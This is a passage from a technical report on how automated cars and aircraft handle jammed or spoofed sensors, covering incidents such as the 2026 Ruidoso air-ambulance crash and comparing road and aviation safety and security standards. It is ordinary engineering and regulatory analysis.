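Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying to Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's flight briefing had included a warning about it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

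| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet too high. They report losing GPS and ask for a heading. |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. The crew, who had requested a satellite-based approach, change to one that uses a ground radio beam. |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming. |
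| 00:08 | The crew report seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears them to land visually. |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming. |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the mountain at about 9,950 feet. |

The night was clear but moonless, and mountains rising to 10,201 feet stood between the aircraft and the airport. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, retired airline pilot John Cox said that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft. He asked why the crew would fly into a mountain if they could see the runway. One possible explanation is that town lights can remain visible above unlit ground, but the preliminary report does not give a cause. The final report is due in 2027.

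The ground-based fallback may also have been unavailable. Both instrument approaches at the airport require a local altimeter setting, but the airport's automatic weather station was out of service. The NTSB does not say whether the crew had another way to get the setting. The crews of three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one had trouble identifying a ground beacon, so the controller had to help several crews at once.

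According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), some military tests in the region involve spoofing, and the Army uses jammers around the range to keep the false signals from misleading civil aircraft. Jamming is safe only if crews can navigate without GPS.

### When an automated car's fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which led it to pull over. The car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognize that she was under the car.

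In this case, pulling over was much more dangerous than staying still, although it can protect passengers and keep traffic moving after a minor collision. It also depended on the same perception software that had just misread the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. A safer design would require positive evidence that the area around and under the car is clear before the car moves again.

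Stopping can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo taxis stopped at junctions or in traffic. Waymo said its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go, and the number of requests caused delays. The company temporarily suspended its service.

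The cars' sensors had not failed, but the cars all depended on the same remote staff. A fallback that works well for one car can fail when many need it at once. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60 (invented figures). After 15 minutes, 300 requests are queued and the next car has to wait seven and a half minutes.

### Forced stops as an attack

An attacker may be able to stop a vehicle by setting off its checks, without having to fool them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Similarly, a spoofed reading too crude to mislead a car could still trigger an alarm and make it stop, and a more sensitive detector could make this easier.

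Interference can also force aircraft to divert. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, because the approaches it used there depended on GPS. Flights resumed after the airport introduced an approach that did not need GPS. An attacker is much less able to force a diversion when aircraft do not depend on a single sensor to land.

Cars can use the same principle by staying able to drive slowly without the rejected sensor. If an alarm sounds in the middle of a junction, a car travelling at 20 km/h needs 2.7 seconds to travel another 15 metres. With an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s², its inertial sensors could keep it in its lane for 3.4 seconds. If its remaining sensors show that the way is clear, finishing the crossing is probably safer than stopping there. If they do not, the car should stop, because an attacker could also exploit a rule that it always continues.

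To limit the effect of stops across a whole fleet, cars need to be able to move out of traffic without waiting for remote staff. Developers should also test how often someone could deliberately trigger a stop, because the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving does not measure this.

### When to trust the sensor again

A normal reading is weak evidence that an attack has ended. An attacker can pause, and some receivers keep false satellite orbit data in memory for hours. The Qantas accident described earlier showed the danger of accepting data again only because a waiting period has ended.

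The returning sensor should agree with a source that did not share its error, but that source may have become less accurate in the meantime. After two hours on inertial navigation, an aircraft's sideways position could be off by 3.2 nautical miles at the 95% level, so a false satellite position 2 miles to one side would still fall within the expected error. The innovation test described earlier has the same weakness, because its allowance for prediction error grows during the outage. Ground beacons or radar can provide a tighter check if they do not depend on the same satellites.

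Repeatedly checking whether a rejected sensor can be used again also increases the risk of accepting false readings. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of accepting a sensor that is still giving false readings, independently of earlier checks. If the vehicle checks once a second, it has about a 45% chance of accepting the sensor within a minute. If it waits 1 second before the first check and doubles the wait each time, it makes only five checks in that minute, and the chance falls to about 5%.

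Engineers can also make the limit for accepting a sensor again stricter than the limit for rejecting it. For example, a system might reject a position that differs from another source by more than 300 metres, then accept it again only after the difference has stayed below 150 metres for a minute. This prevents rapid switching when the difference is close to the limit. If the system soon rejects the sensor again, it can keep the sensor out of use until someone inspects it.

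The taxiing demonstration uses a different test for recovery. After the aircraft slows or stops, its confidence monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data before the aircraft resumes normal taxiing. This check makes sense after glare or poor light, but forged data can also resemble the training data.

When the ISD-SLAM defence restarts lidar localisation, Nagata and colleagues estimate the car's movement since detection by assuming constant velocity. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds in that time, the estimate will be 9 metres too far ahead. The car should therefore check its position against the map before it returns to normal speed.

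Aircraft crews may not know whether a receiver has recovered properly. EASA asks airlines to report all spoofing events, including cases where GPS does not return within a reasonable time after the aircraft leaves the affected area. Such reports can help manufacturers find receivers that need a restart or repair before the next flight.

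## What road-vehicle rules require

Road-vehicle standards sort hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system that works as designed, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. UN Regulation No. 155 makes protection against attacks a legal condition for selling cars in the EU and many other countries. If a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the hazard could fall under any of these documents, depending on what caused the false detection. UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, both from 2026, instead require one safety case for the whole automated driving system.

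### One ghost obstacle under three standards

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard because its lidar reports a solid object 20 metres ahead on an empty road.

ISO 26262 applies if a failed timing circuit in the lidar makes the car brake needlessly. Engineers rate this hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily someone could prevent the harm. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing. For level D, the standard suggests that random hardware failures should defeat the safety goal less than once per 100 million hours.

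ISO 21448 applies when a working lidar detects a ghost object because a shop window reflected its pulses. In this standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design or its performance, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes it. Developers list the triggering conditions they can foresee, such as glass, wet roads and light from other cars' lidars, and test the car in them. They also test widely on roads and in simulation to find others they did not foresee. They can then improve the software or remove certain streets from the operational design domain.

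If someone has injected the false light, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. Developers work out what harm an attack could do and how an attacker could carry it out. They commonly rate its feasibility from very low to high, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and show that it has assessed the risks to each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed GNSS messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its sensor example is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor, so the manufacturer must work out how the threat applies to lidar.

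| Cause of the ghost | Document | Limits in its scope clause |
|---|---|---|
| Failed timing circuit | ISO 26262 | Does not address the nominal performance of a working system |
| Reflection from a window | ISO 21448 | Excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a feature |
| Injected light | ISO/SAE 21434 | Prescribes no particular security technology; covers only systems developed or modified after its publication in 2021 |

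### What can fall between them

The car receives the same false points in all three cases and has to respond before anyone knows the cause, even though the standards draw clear boundaries between them. Light from another car's lidar can produce the same ghost as an attack, but it falls under ISO 21448 because nobody intended it. A mirror that someone puts by the road to mislead cars is a threat under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the attacker touched no electronics. A security team that looks mainly for ways into the car's network could easily miss the mirror, and the team working on reflections may exclude it because it is an attack.

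The teams may also weaken each other's work. If the team handling reflections makes the software ignore objects that last no more than three scans, an attacker only has to make a phantom object last for four. A second lidar of the same model may help to meet the ISO 26262 failure target but do little against injected light. ISO 26262 does require an analysis of failures that redundant parts might share, but the standard covers malfunctions rather than attacks.

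The results are also hard to add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer accepts at most 10 harmful needless stops in 100 million hours. The fault analysis predicts 2 and the reflection analysis predicts 5, which leaves 3 for attacks. The security analysis rates the feasibility of an attack as "low", which doesn't show whether attacks would cause more than 3 stops. Each team can therefore meet its own standard without anyone showing that the total is acceptable. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff, but that requirement doesn't settle how to combine the results.

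### UN Regulation No. 185 and the global regulation

The UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. GTR No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

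Both require a manufacturer to operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that these systems must be audited and that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. The manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and keep monitoring its vehicles after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), WP.29's co-chair for the work told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

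A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, because false points were injected into its lidar data, does worse than the careful human driver it has to match, who would see an empty road and not brake. A safety case could still argue that such stops are rare or harmless.

The rules cover driving in normal, critical and failure situations. A June 2026 amendment to the global text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns the manufacturer's description of how each automated feature responds to failures. The response can include fallback operation, redundancy, different types of system or the removal of automated functions. The amendment also describes fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", these texts' term for the minimal risk condition, and sets limits on deceleration.

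It matters whether a spoofed sensor counts as a failure at all, because nothing in it has broken. Requirement 6.1.4.2 refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the three words no separate meanings. Together they cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain. The explanation includes:

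- warning signals from other vehicle systems
- faults without a warning signal that a driver would notice
- faults within the automated driving system itself.

On this reading, a lidar that can no longer support safe driving because of injected light would probably count. But the car cannot respond to a failure it has not detected, so the manufacturer still needs evidence about failures the car misses.

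### Recording and reporting a false reading

Cars must record data that investigators can use after an incident. The June amendment requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Images of an empty road would be good evidence that a car had braked for a phantom obstacle. They would help less with the slow satellite drift described earlier. If the averaging test's alarm triggered the recording, the images would begin when the car's estimated position was already more than 46 metres wrong.

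Manufacturers must also report certain failures. An August 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would define these to include a loss of redundancy, reduced driving capability, and hardware failures that prevent the system from performing the whole driving task. A spoofed lidar might count as reduced capability but would not be a hardware failure, so a manufacturer that looked only for broken parts could miss a failure it has to report.

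Forced stops may go unreported too. SAE, the engineering body, pointed out in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An attacker who repeatedly made cars stop at a junction might therefore leave little trace in these reports unless the stops led to another reportable event.

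The European Commission has tested measures that could reveal danger before a crash. On driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both are useful warning signs if the measured distance is correct. But if an attack hides a vehicle from the car's sensors, the car's own log may contain no near miss.

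### When the rules take effect

The regulation can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will then be adopted and enter into force on the same day. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. Once in force, the regulation will not automatically allow driverless cars on public roads, because individual countries must still grant approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

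A guidance document will explain the requirements and the evidence that manufacturers should provide. WP.29 is due to consider it informally in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The regulation could therefore be in force for about two months before the guidance is final.

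Negotiators are already preparing amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. It also suggested considering how an automated car should perform when it expects remote help and gets none, which was part of the problem during the San Francisco power cut. Japan has raised the issue of cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may be unable to tell whether a false reading caused a crash in such a car, because it is hard to trace why the model produced a given decision.

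Regulation No. 155 still covers cybersecurity, so a manufacturer has one management system for safety and another for security. The safety case needs results from both. The Netherlands has proposed an additional management system for AI, which would cover training data, testing, changes to a model and monitoring in use. The proposal would regulate the manufacturer's procedures rather than prescribe tests for the AI.

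### A European rule on wrong positions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves without a driver. It removes the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year per type for this use and caps the cars' speed at 30 km/h. Where a car relies on outside information, such as data from sensors in the car park, the regulation requires "availability, compatibility and security" of that information during operation.

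It also covers a car that only seems to have left the area where it may drive, for example because of a "temporary inaccuracy in the geographical localisation of the vehicle". If the car is then confirmed to be inside the area, it may continue at once and need not enter a minimal risk condition. This avoids needless stops when the measured position briefly jumps. The clause does not specify what must confirm the position, so a safety case should name a source other than the suspect receiver, such as markers on the car park walls.

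The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the regulation specifies the basic tests. In one, testers block the car's path with the smallest road user it is designed to detect, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object. This test shows whether the car detects real objects, but not how it responds to phantom ones.

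### Three voluntary standards for the safety case

UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding. However, manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to support an approval under Regulation No. 155.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating the safety case of an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address, including sensor faults and degradation, machine learning, and failures shared by redundant parts. It requires a plan for cybersecurity but leaves the technical detail to other standards. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show during operation whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a developer who claimed that the camera and lidar rarely disagree could count disagreements per 1,000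 km. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for vehicle tests or say how much risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers hardware faults, design errors and what it calls output insufficiencies, such as a network failing to recognise a pedestrian. Developers must support their safety argument with evidence about training data and testing, and plan for monitoring during operation. The standard is most useful for uncertain or unfamiliar inputs and less useful for convincing forgeries, because a network that labels a forged car "car" is arguably working as designed.

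ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing whole automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. A person must take over when asked at level 3, but not at level 4 while the car is within its operational design domain. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* "outlines cybersecurity considerations", according to its scope clause, and exempts systems already in development or operation when it was published. A company could therefore follow the document closely and still need a separate analysis of forged readings.

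### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts once vehicles are on the road. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Congress was still considering bills that could create a federal framework for automated vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not automatically take effect in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of a new global regulation into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

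NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA described driverless cars entering emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448. A regulator can therefore treat poor perception as a safety problem even when no sensor is broken or spoofed.

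Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, which is similar to the UN's. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the detailed rules are complete, developers cannot be sure what evidence about spoofing they will need in a British safety case.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the UN negotiators that its national regulation builds on the draft global text with "additional and more detailed provisions". China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, is already more prescriptive, with technical requirements and test methods as well as requirements for a management system. It began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026.

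### Whether to set a pass mark for spoofing

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a car with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless independent assessors review them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' American trade group, similarly asked for clear, objective, performance-based requirements and called several definitions in the draft too vague. Applied to spoofing, the objection is that a manufacturer can follow every required procedure without meeting a fixed limit on how far a forged reading may move the car.

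An earlier UN rule shows what a fixed limit looks like. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision when the time left before impact is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An engineer can test this on a track and two laboratories should reach the same verdict. But the test uses a real vehicle and healthy sensors, so passing it is not evidence of resistance to spoofing.

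Supporters of the process-based approach can reply that such limits become outdated. Regulation No. 157 originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the UN later had to amend it to allow 130 km/h. Attacks change faster, and a lidar test based on the few hundred false points of early attacks would have been out of date by 2024. Manufacturers can also design cars to pass a specific test without making them safer. A car tuned to reject one published pattern of false points might be no safer against other patterns. Something similar happened with emissions tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and polluted far more on the road.

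These are good reasons to revise tests and keep some details secret, but weaker reasons to have no tests. Negotiators already plan at least two rounds of amendments to Regulation No. 185, which could cover new attacks. Without common criteria, approval authorities may accept very different levels of protection. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient decision in one country can put a weakly protected car on the roads of many others.

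Tests alone can't show that a car will withstand spoofing. If a car passes 20 out of 20 independent spoofing tests, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence, and that figure covers only attacks like those tested. The manufacturer has to explain in its analysis why the car should withstand other kinds of attack.

Combining the two seems more useful than either alone. The original Regulation No. 157 required manufacturers to declare how far ahead their sensors could detect vehicles. The minimum was 46 metres, and testers verified the declared figure. A rule on spoofing could similarly require manufacturers to declare the largest position error, and the widest block of false or missing lidar points, that a car can tolerate at each speed. The authority would set a minimum and choose its own tests up to the declared limits. Manufacturers could choose their defences,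 and regulators could raise the minimum as attacks improved.

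## What aviation rules require

An airliner manufacturer obtains a type certificate, the approval of a design, by showing that the aircraft complies with several hundred separate requirements, set out in CS-25 in Europe and Part 25 in the United States. It does not submit a single safety case, unlike a carmaker seeking approval under UN Regulation No. 185. Requirement 25.1309 covers failures, and manufacturers show compliance with it through a system safety assessment. Europe's CS 25.1319 covers attacks, and the FAA proposed a matching American rule in 2024.

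Explicit safety cases are common elsewhere in aviation. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that changes its equipment or procedures must document an argument that the changed service will meet its safety criteria and keep meeting them. European drone operators planning riskier flights usually follow a method called SORA. They rate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then assemble evidence that their safeguards match that danger. One of SORA's objectives is that outside services, such as satellite navigation, are adequate for the flight. The British military rule *Cyber Security for Airworthiness and Air Safety* says that cybersecurity work should contribute to each aircraft's safety case.

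For an airliner, the reasoning about a false satellite position is spread over several assessments, and a gap between them is easy to miss.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Engineers sort failure conditions by their worst credible effect. Each class has a maximum allowed probability and a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment and software.

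| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

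The last target comes from old accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all the systems of a new design together to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so each may occur no more than once per billion flight hours. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

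Two SAE documents from 2023, ARP4754B on development and ARP4761A on safety assessment, describe the usual process:

1. List each function and the ways it could fail, including giving wrong information without a warning, and assign a severity.
2. Divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system, usually with a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to the bad outcome.
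3. Check that failures the tree treats as independent really are.
4. Repeat the calculation with failure rates for the equipment as built.

Engineers commonly rate a misleading position as major during cruise and hazardous on a precision approach. In an example with invented numbers, a receiver gives a false position once in 100,000 hours, and a comparison with the inertial system misses it one time in 1,000. The crew are then misled once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the hazardous limit. But if the inertial unit takes corrections from GPS and follows the false position, the comparison may miss it every time. The crew would then be misled once in 100,000 hours, 100 times the limit.

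The third step, common-cause analysis, is meant to find such links. ARP4761A divides it into three studies. Zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together, which one leak could damage. Particular-risks analysis traces what threats such as fire, bird strikes and burst tyres could hit. Common-mode analysis looks for anything else that could defeat supposedly independent parts, such as shared software, maintenance or data. A forged satellite signal fits best in the common-mode study, but it will be covered only if analysts think to include it.

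### Why a forged signal fits the failure assessment badly

The guidance for 25.1309 covers outside events as well as equipment failures. The consultancy AFuzion's *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper* points out that the definition of "event" leaves out deliberate human interference. The European text lists the condition of navigation services as an example of an event but excludes sabotage. Interference that spills over from a distant war could therefore count as an outside event, but the same signal aimed at the aircraft would not.

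If a safety case treats spoofing as an outside condition, the aircraft's defences against it must very rarely fail. OPSGROUP estimated that 1,500 flights a day were spoofed in August 2024. If there are 100,000 flights a day worldwide, averaging two hours each, that is one spoofed flight for every 133 flight hours. To keep a hazardous effect below one in 10 million hours, the defences could fail on no more than one spoofed flight in 75,000. On a two-hour route where every flight is spoofed, they could fail on only one in 5 million. No published test of a spoofing detector comes close to showing a failure rate that low, so the safety case would have to rely on several independent defences or show that the effect is less severe.

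### The security assessment

Until recently, regulators set security requirements one aircraft at a time. According to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the agency began with the Boeing 787 and issued 68 sets of special conditions on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. EASA added a general requirement to CS-25 in 2020, using wording from an American advisory committee in which it had taken part. It requires manufacturers to protect the aircraft's systems from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety, and to consider the systems separately and in relation to one another. The FAA explains that threats can spread from one system to the next, as false satellite positions do.

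EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes an acceptable way to comply. To assess the risk from a forged position, the manufacturer would list the functions that use the position and the ways a false one could reach them. It would then take the severity of the effects from the safety assessment and judge how hard the attack would be, given the protection already in place. If the risk were unacceptable, the manufacturer would add protection and repeat the analysis.

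The rules set no numerical limit for attacks equivalent to the one-in-a-billion failure rate, because they assess how difficult an attack is instead of how often it would occur. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the aircraft. EASA notes that a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

AMC 20-42 accepts standards that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish under paired numbers. DO-326A/ED-202A sets out the security process, and DO-356A/ED-203A gives the methods. According to *DO-326A Explained*, a guide from the software vendor Jama Software, the process has seven steps and runs in parallel with the safety work. The two efforts therefore need a deliberate exchange of results, much like the separate analyses under the road-vehicle standards.

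### Whether "unauthorised interaction" covers jamming and spoofing

Whether the security assessment has to consider satellite interference depends on the definition. The wording varies slightly among the proposed American rule, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), and the scope clauses of the two process standards. Those clauses appear in the catalogue of GlobalSpec, a seller of technical standards.

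| Document | Named as included | Named as excluded |
|---|---|---|
| DO-326 and ED-202, security process (GlobalSpec) | Malware, "logical effects of external systems" | Physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming |
| DO-356, methods, 2018 edition (RTCA) | Malware, forged data, effects of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic disturbance |
| Proposed rule 25.1319 (FAA) | Malware, effects of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming |

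The definition does not cover jamming but probably covers spoofing, although no version mentions spoofing by name. A false position is forged data in the ordinary sense, and the FAA lists digital data from GPS and its augmentation systems among the sources of vulnerability. But a manufacturer could argue that a forged radio signal is an "electromagnetic disturbance", or point out that an authentic satellite message replayed late contains no forged data. These readings seem strained because the receiver processes either signal as valid information. Still, the applicant and the authority would do well to settle the question in writing before the assessment begins.

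Manufacturers must still deal with jamming even though the security definition excludes it, because loss of satellite navigation is a failure condition under 25.1309, whatever causes it. An aircraft often encounters jamming first and spoofing a few minutes later. If one team assesses the loss and another the false position, neither may consider an aircraft that has already lost one source of navigation when the false position appears. The security definition also excludes accidental false signals, since it covers only intentional acts, so the re-radiators behind the false terrain warnings of 2010 would have to go into the safety assessment.

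CS 25.1319 applies to new designs and to changes to existing ones, so it does not require a new security assessment for every older airliner. But EASA expects manufacturers whose products have been through the process to assess threats they did not foresee, and to tell operators and the authority when a new threat is unacceptable. The rise in spoofing since 2023 is a clear candidate for such an assessment.

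Drones may come under the same definition. *Hacker No Fly Zone*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports an FAA proposal that drone manufacturers protect their products from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions. The definition excludes jamming, which is one of the most likely ways for small drones to lose track of their position because they often have no good substitute for satellite navigation.

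### The European action plan

Certification rules change slowly, and in June 2025 ministers from 13 EU countries asked the European Commission for immediate action on interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates Europe's air traffic network, responded with a plan dated February 2026. They assume that interference will persist and aim to contain the threat for at least three years, keeping flights safe and, where possible, not reducing airspace capacity. According to the plan, nobody can fit technical solutions to every aircraft type in the short term. Until aircraft have them, safety depends mainly on crews, controllers and ground equipment.

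| Timing | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Study portable spoofing detectors and interference maps on pilots' tablets; agree when an area counts as affected; set minimum requirements for monitoring tools |
| By 2028 | Simulators that reproduce interference; receivers that recover afterwards; procedures to restore the aircraft's clock and data link |
| 2029 | Standards for newer defences, including special antennas, signal authentication and independent clocks |
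| 2030–2040 | A better beacon network and, if funds allow, other sources of position and time, such as satellites in low orbit |
| After 2030, no date | Aircraft that can detect, report and recover from jamming and spoofing |

ED-259B, the standard for receivers that use several satellite constellations on two frequencies, should go out for open consultation in 2026 or 2027. It would require new receivers to recover after interference, but it will not change those already in aircraft. If airlines replaced 5% of their receivers each year (a hypothetical rate), three-quarters of aircraft would still have old ones after five years.

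Multi-element antennas could detect even the spoofed signals that RAIM misses because they are consistent with one another, but these antennas are further off because EUROCAE has only just started to look at them.

Ground beacons are available now. Many modern aircraft can calculate a position from their distances to two beacons. If each distance has a standard deviation of σ, and the directions to the beacons differ by an angle α, the position error is about

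√2 × σ / sin α

With σ at 0.1 nautical miles, the error is 0.14 nautical miles when the directions to the two beacons are at right angles and 0.28 when they differ by only 30°. Placing beacons where aircraft can receive a well-spaced pair therefore improves the network, and does not always require more beacons. EASA and EUROCONTROL also report work on standards that would let beacons support procedures in which aircraft must monitor their own navigation accuracy, for which most now rely on satellites.

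Existing EU rules make "performance-based" navigation, which can use satellite signals, the norm from 2030 and restrict conventional procedures, including some landings guided by ground radio beams. EASA plans to change these rules before they remove a backup that crews may need. Keeping that backup reliable also takes work, because severe interference has disrupted the flights that check whether ground beacons are accurate.

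The plan lists tasks, not legal requirements, and several of the tasks have no owner or date. It includes no way to measure whether the threat has been contained. EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said that short-term measures had so far mitigated the potential threat but that more was needed (EASA, 2026). At a later workshop with more than 100 experts, manufacturers said that major avionics upgrades were well under way (EASA, *Protecting the backbone of aviation*).

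### What American auditors found

The FAA certifies aircraft and runs American air traffic control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming of radio signals as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or deciding what to do about them. Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined had no completed formal risk assessment.

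The FAA cannot detect all spoofing and jamming as it happens, so it investigates after someone reports a problem. Officials blamed tight budgets for this limitation, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). The article attributes interference around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing and says it delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots there relied instead on ground beacons and guidance from controllers with radar.

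The auditors also found that an attacker could forge the text messages that controllers and airlines send to aircraft, because the links have weak authentication and encryption. A false message could, for example, cancel a clearance. Earlier sections treated the controller as a check on false navigation data. That argument is weaker if the crew cannot be sure a message came from the controller, so a safety case may need to rely on voice contact or radar guidance instead. Voice radio does not authenticate the speaker either, but crews can more easily question an odd instruction in conversation.

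GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all on the FAA's behalf. GAO's criticism is mainly about the airspace system. But according to the report, the FAA does require cybersecurity measures for new aircraft technology through certification and operational approval. An aircraft can therefore meet its own security requirements and still depend on signals and messages whose risks the FAA has not fully assessed.

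### What regulators ask of learned components

Ordinary aircraft software does not wear out, so 25.1309 relies on rigorous development instead of a wear-out rate. At the higher assurance levels, engineers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. This does not work for a neural network because its internal numbers do not correspond to individual requirements. Testing alone is not enough, because a developer would need to test about 3 billion independent images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the network misreads fewer than one in a billion.

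EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, sets out what the agency expects instead. It is guidance, not law, and covers systems that assist or work with a person. Four of its provisions bear directly on false readings, and the last column of the table shows how each is weak against forged data.

| Subject | What developers should do | How forged data could get through |
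|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Define the range of conditions for the learned component and show that the training and test data cover it | A forged scene can lie within every range |
| Input monitoring | Check during operation that inputs stay within those limits, and tell the user when they do not | The position used for the check may be false |
| Uncertainty | State how far test performance should carry over to new data, and monitor confidence in the outputs | The network may be confident about a forgery |
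| Fallback | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection, such as a conventional backup | The backup may use the same false input |

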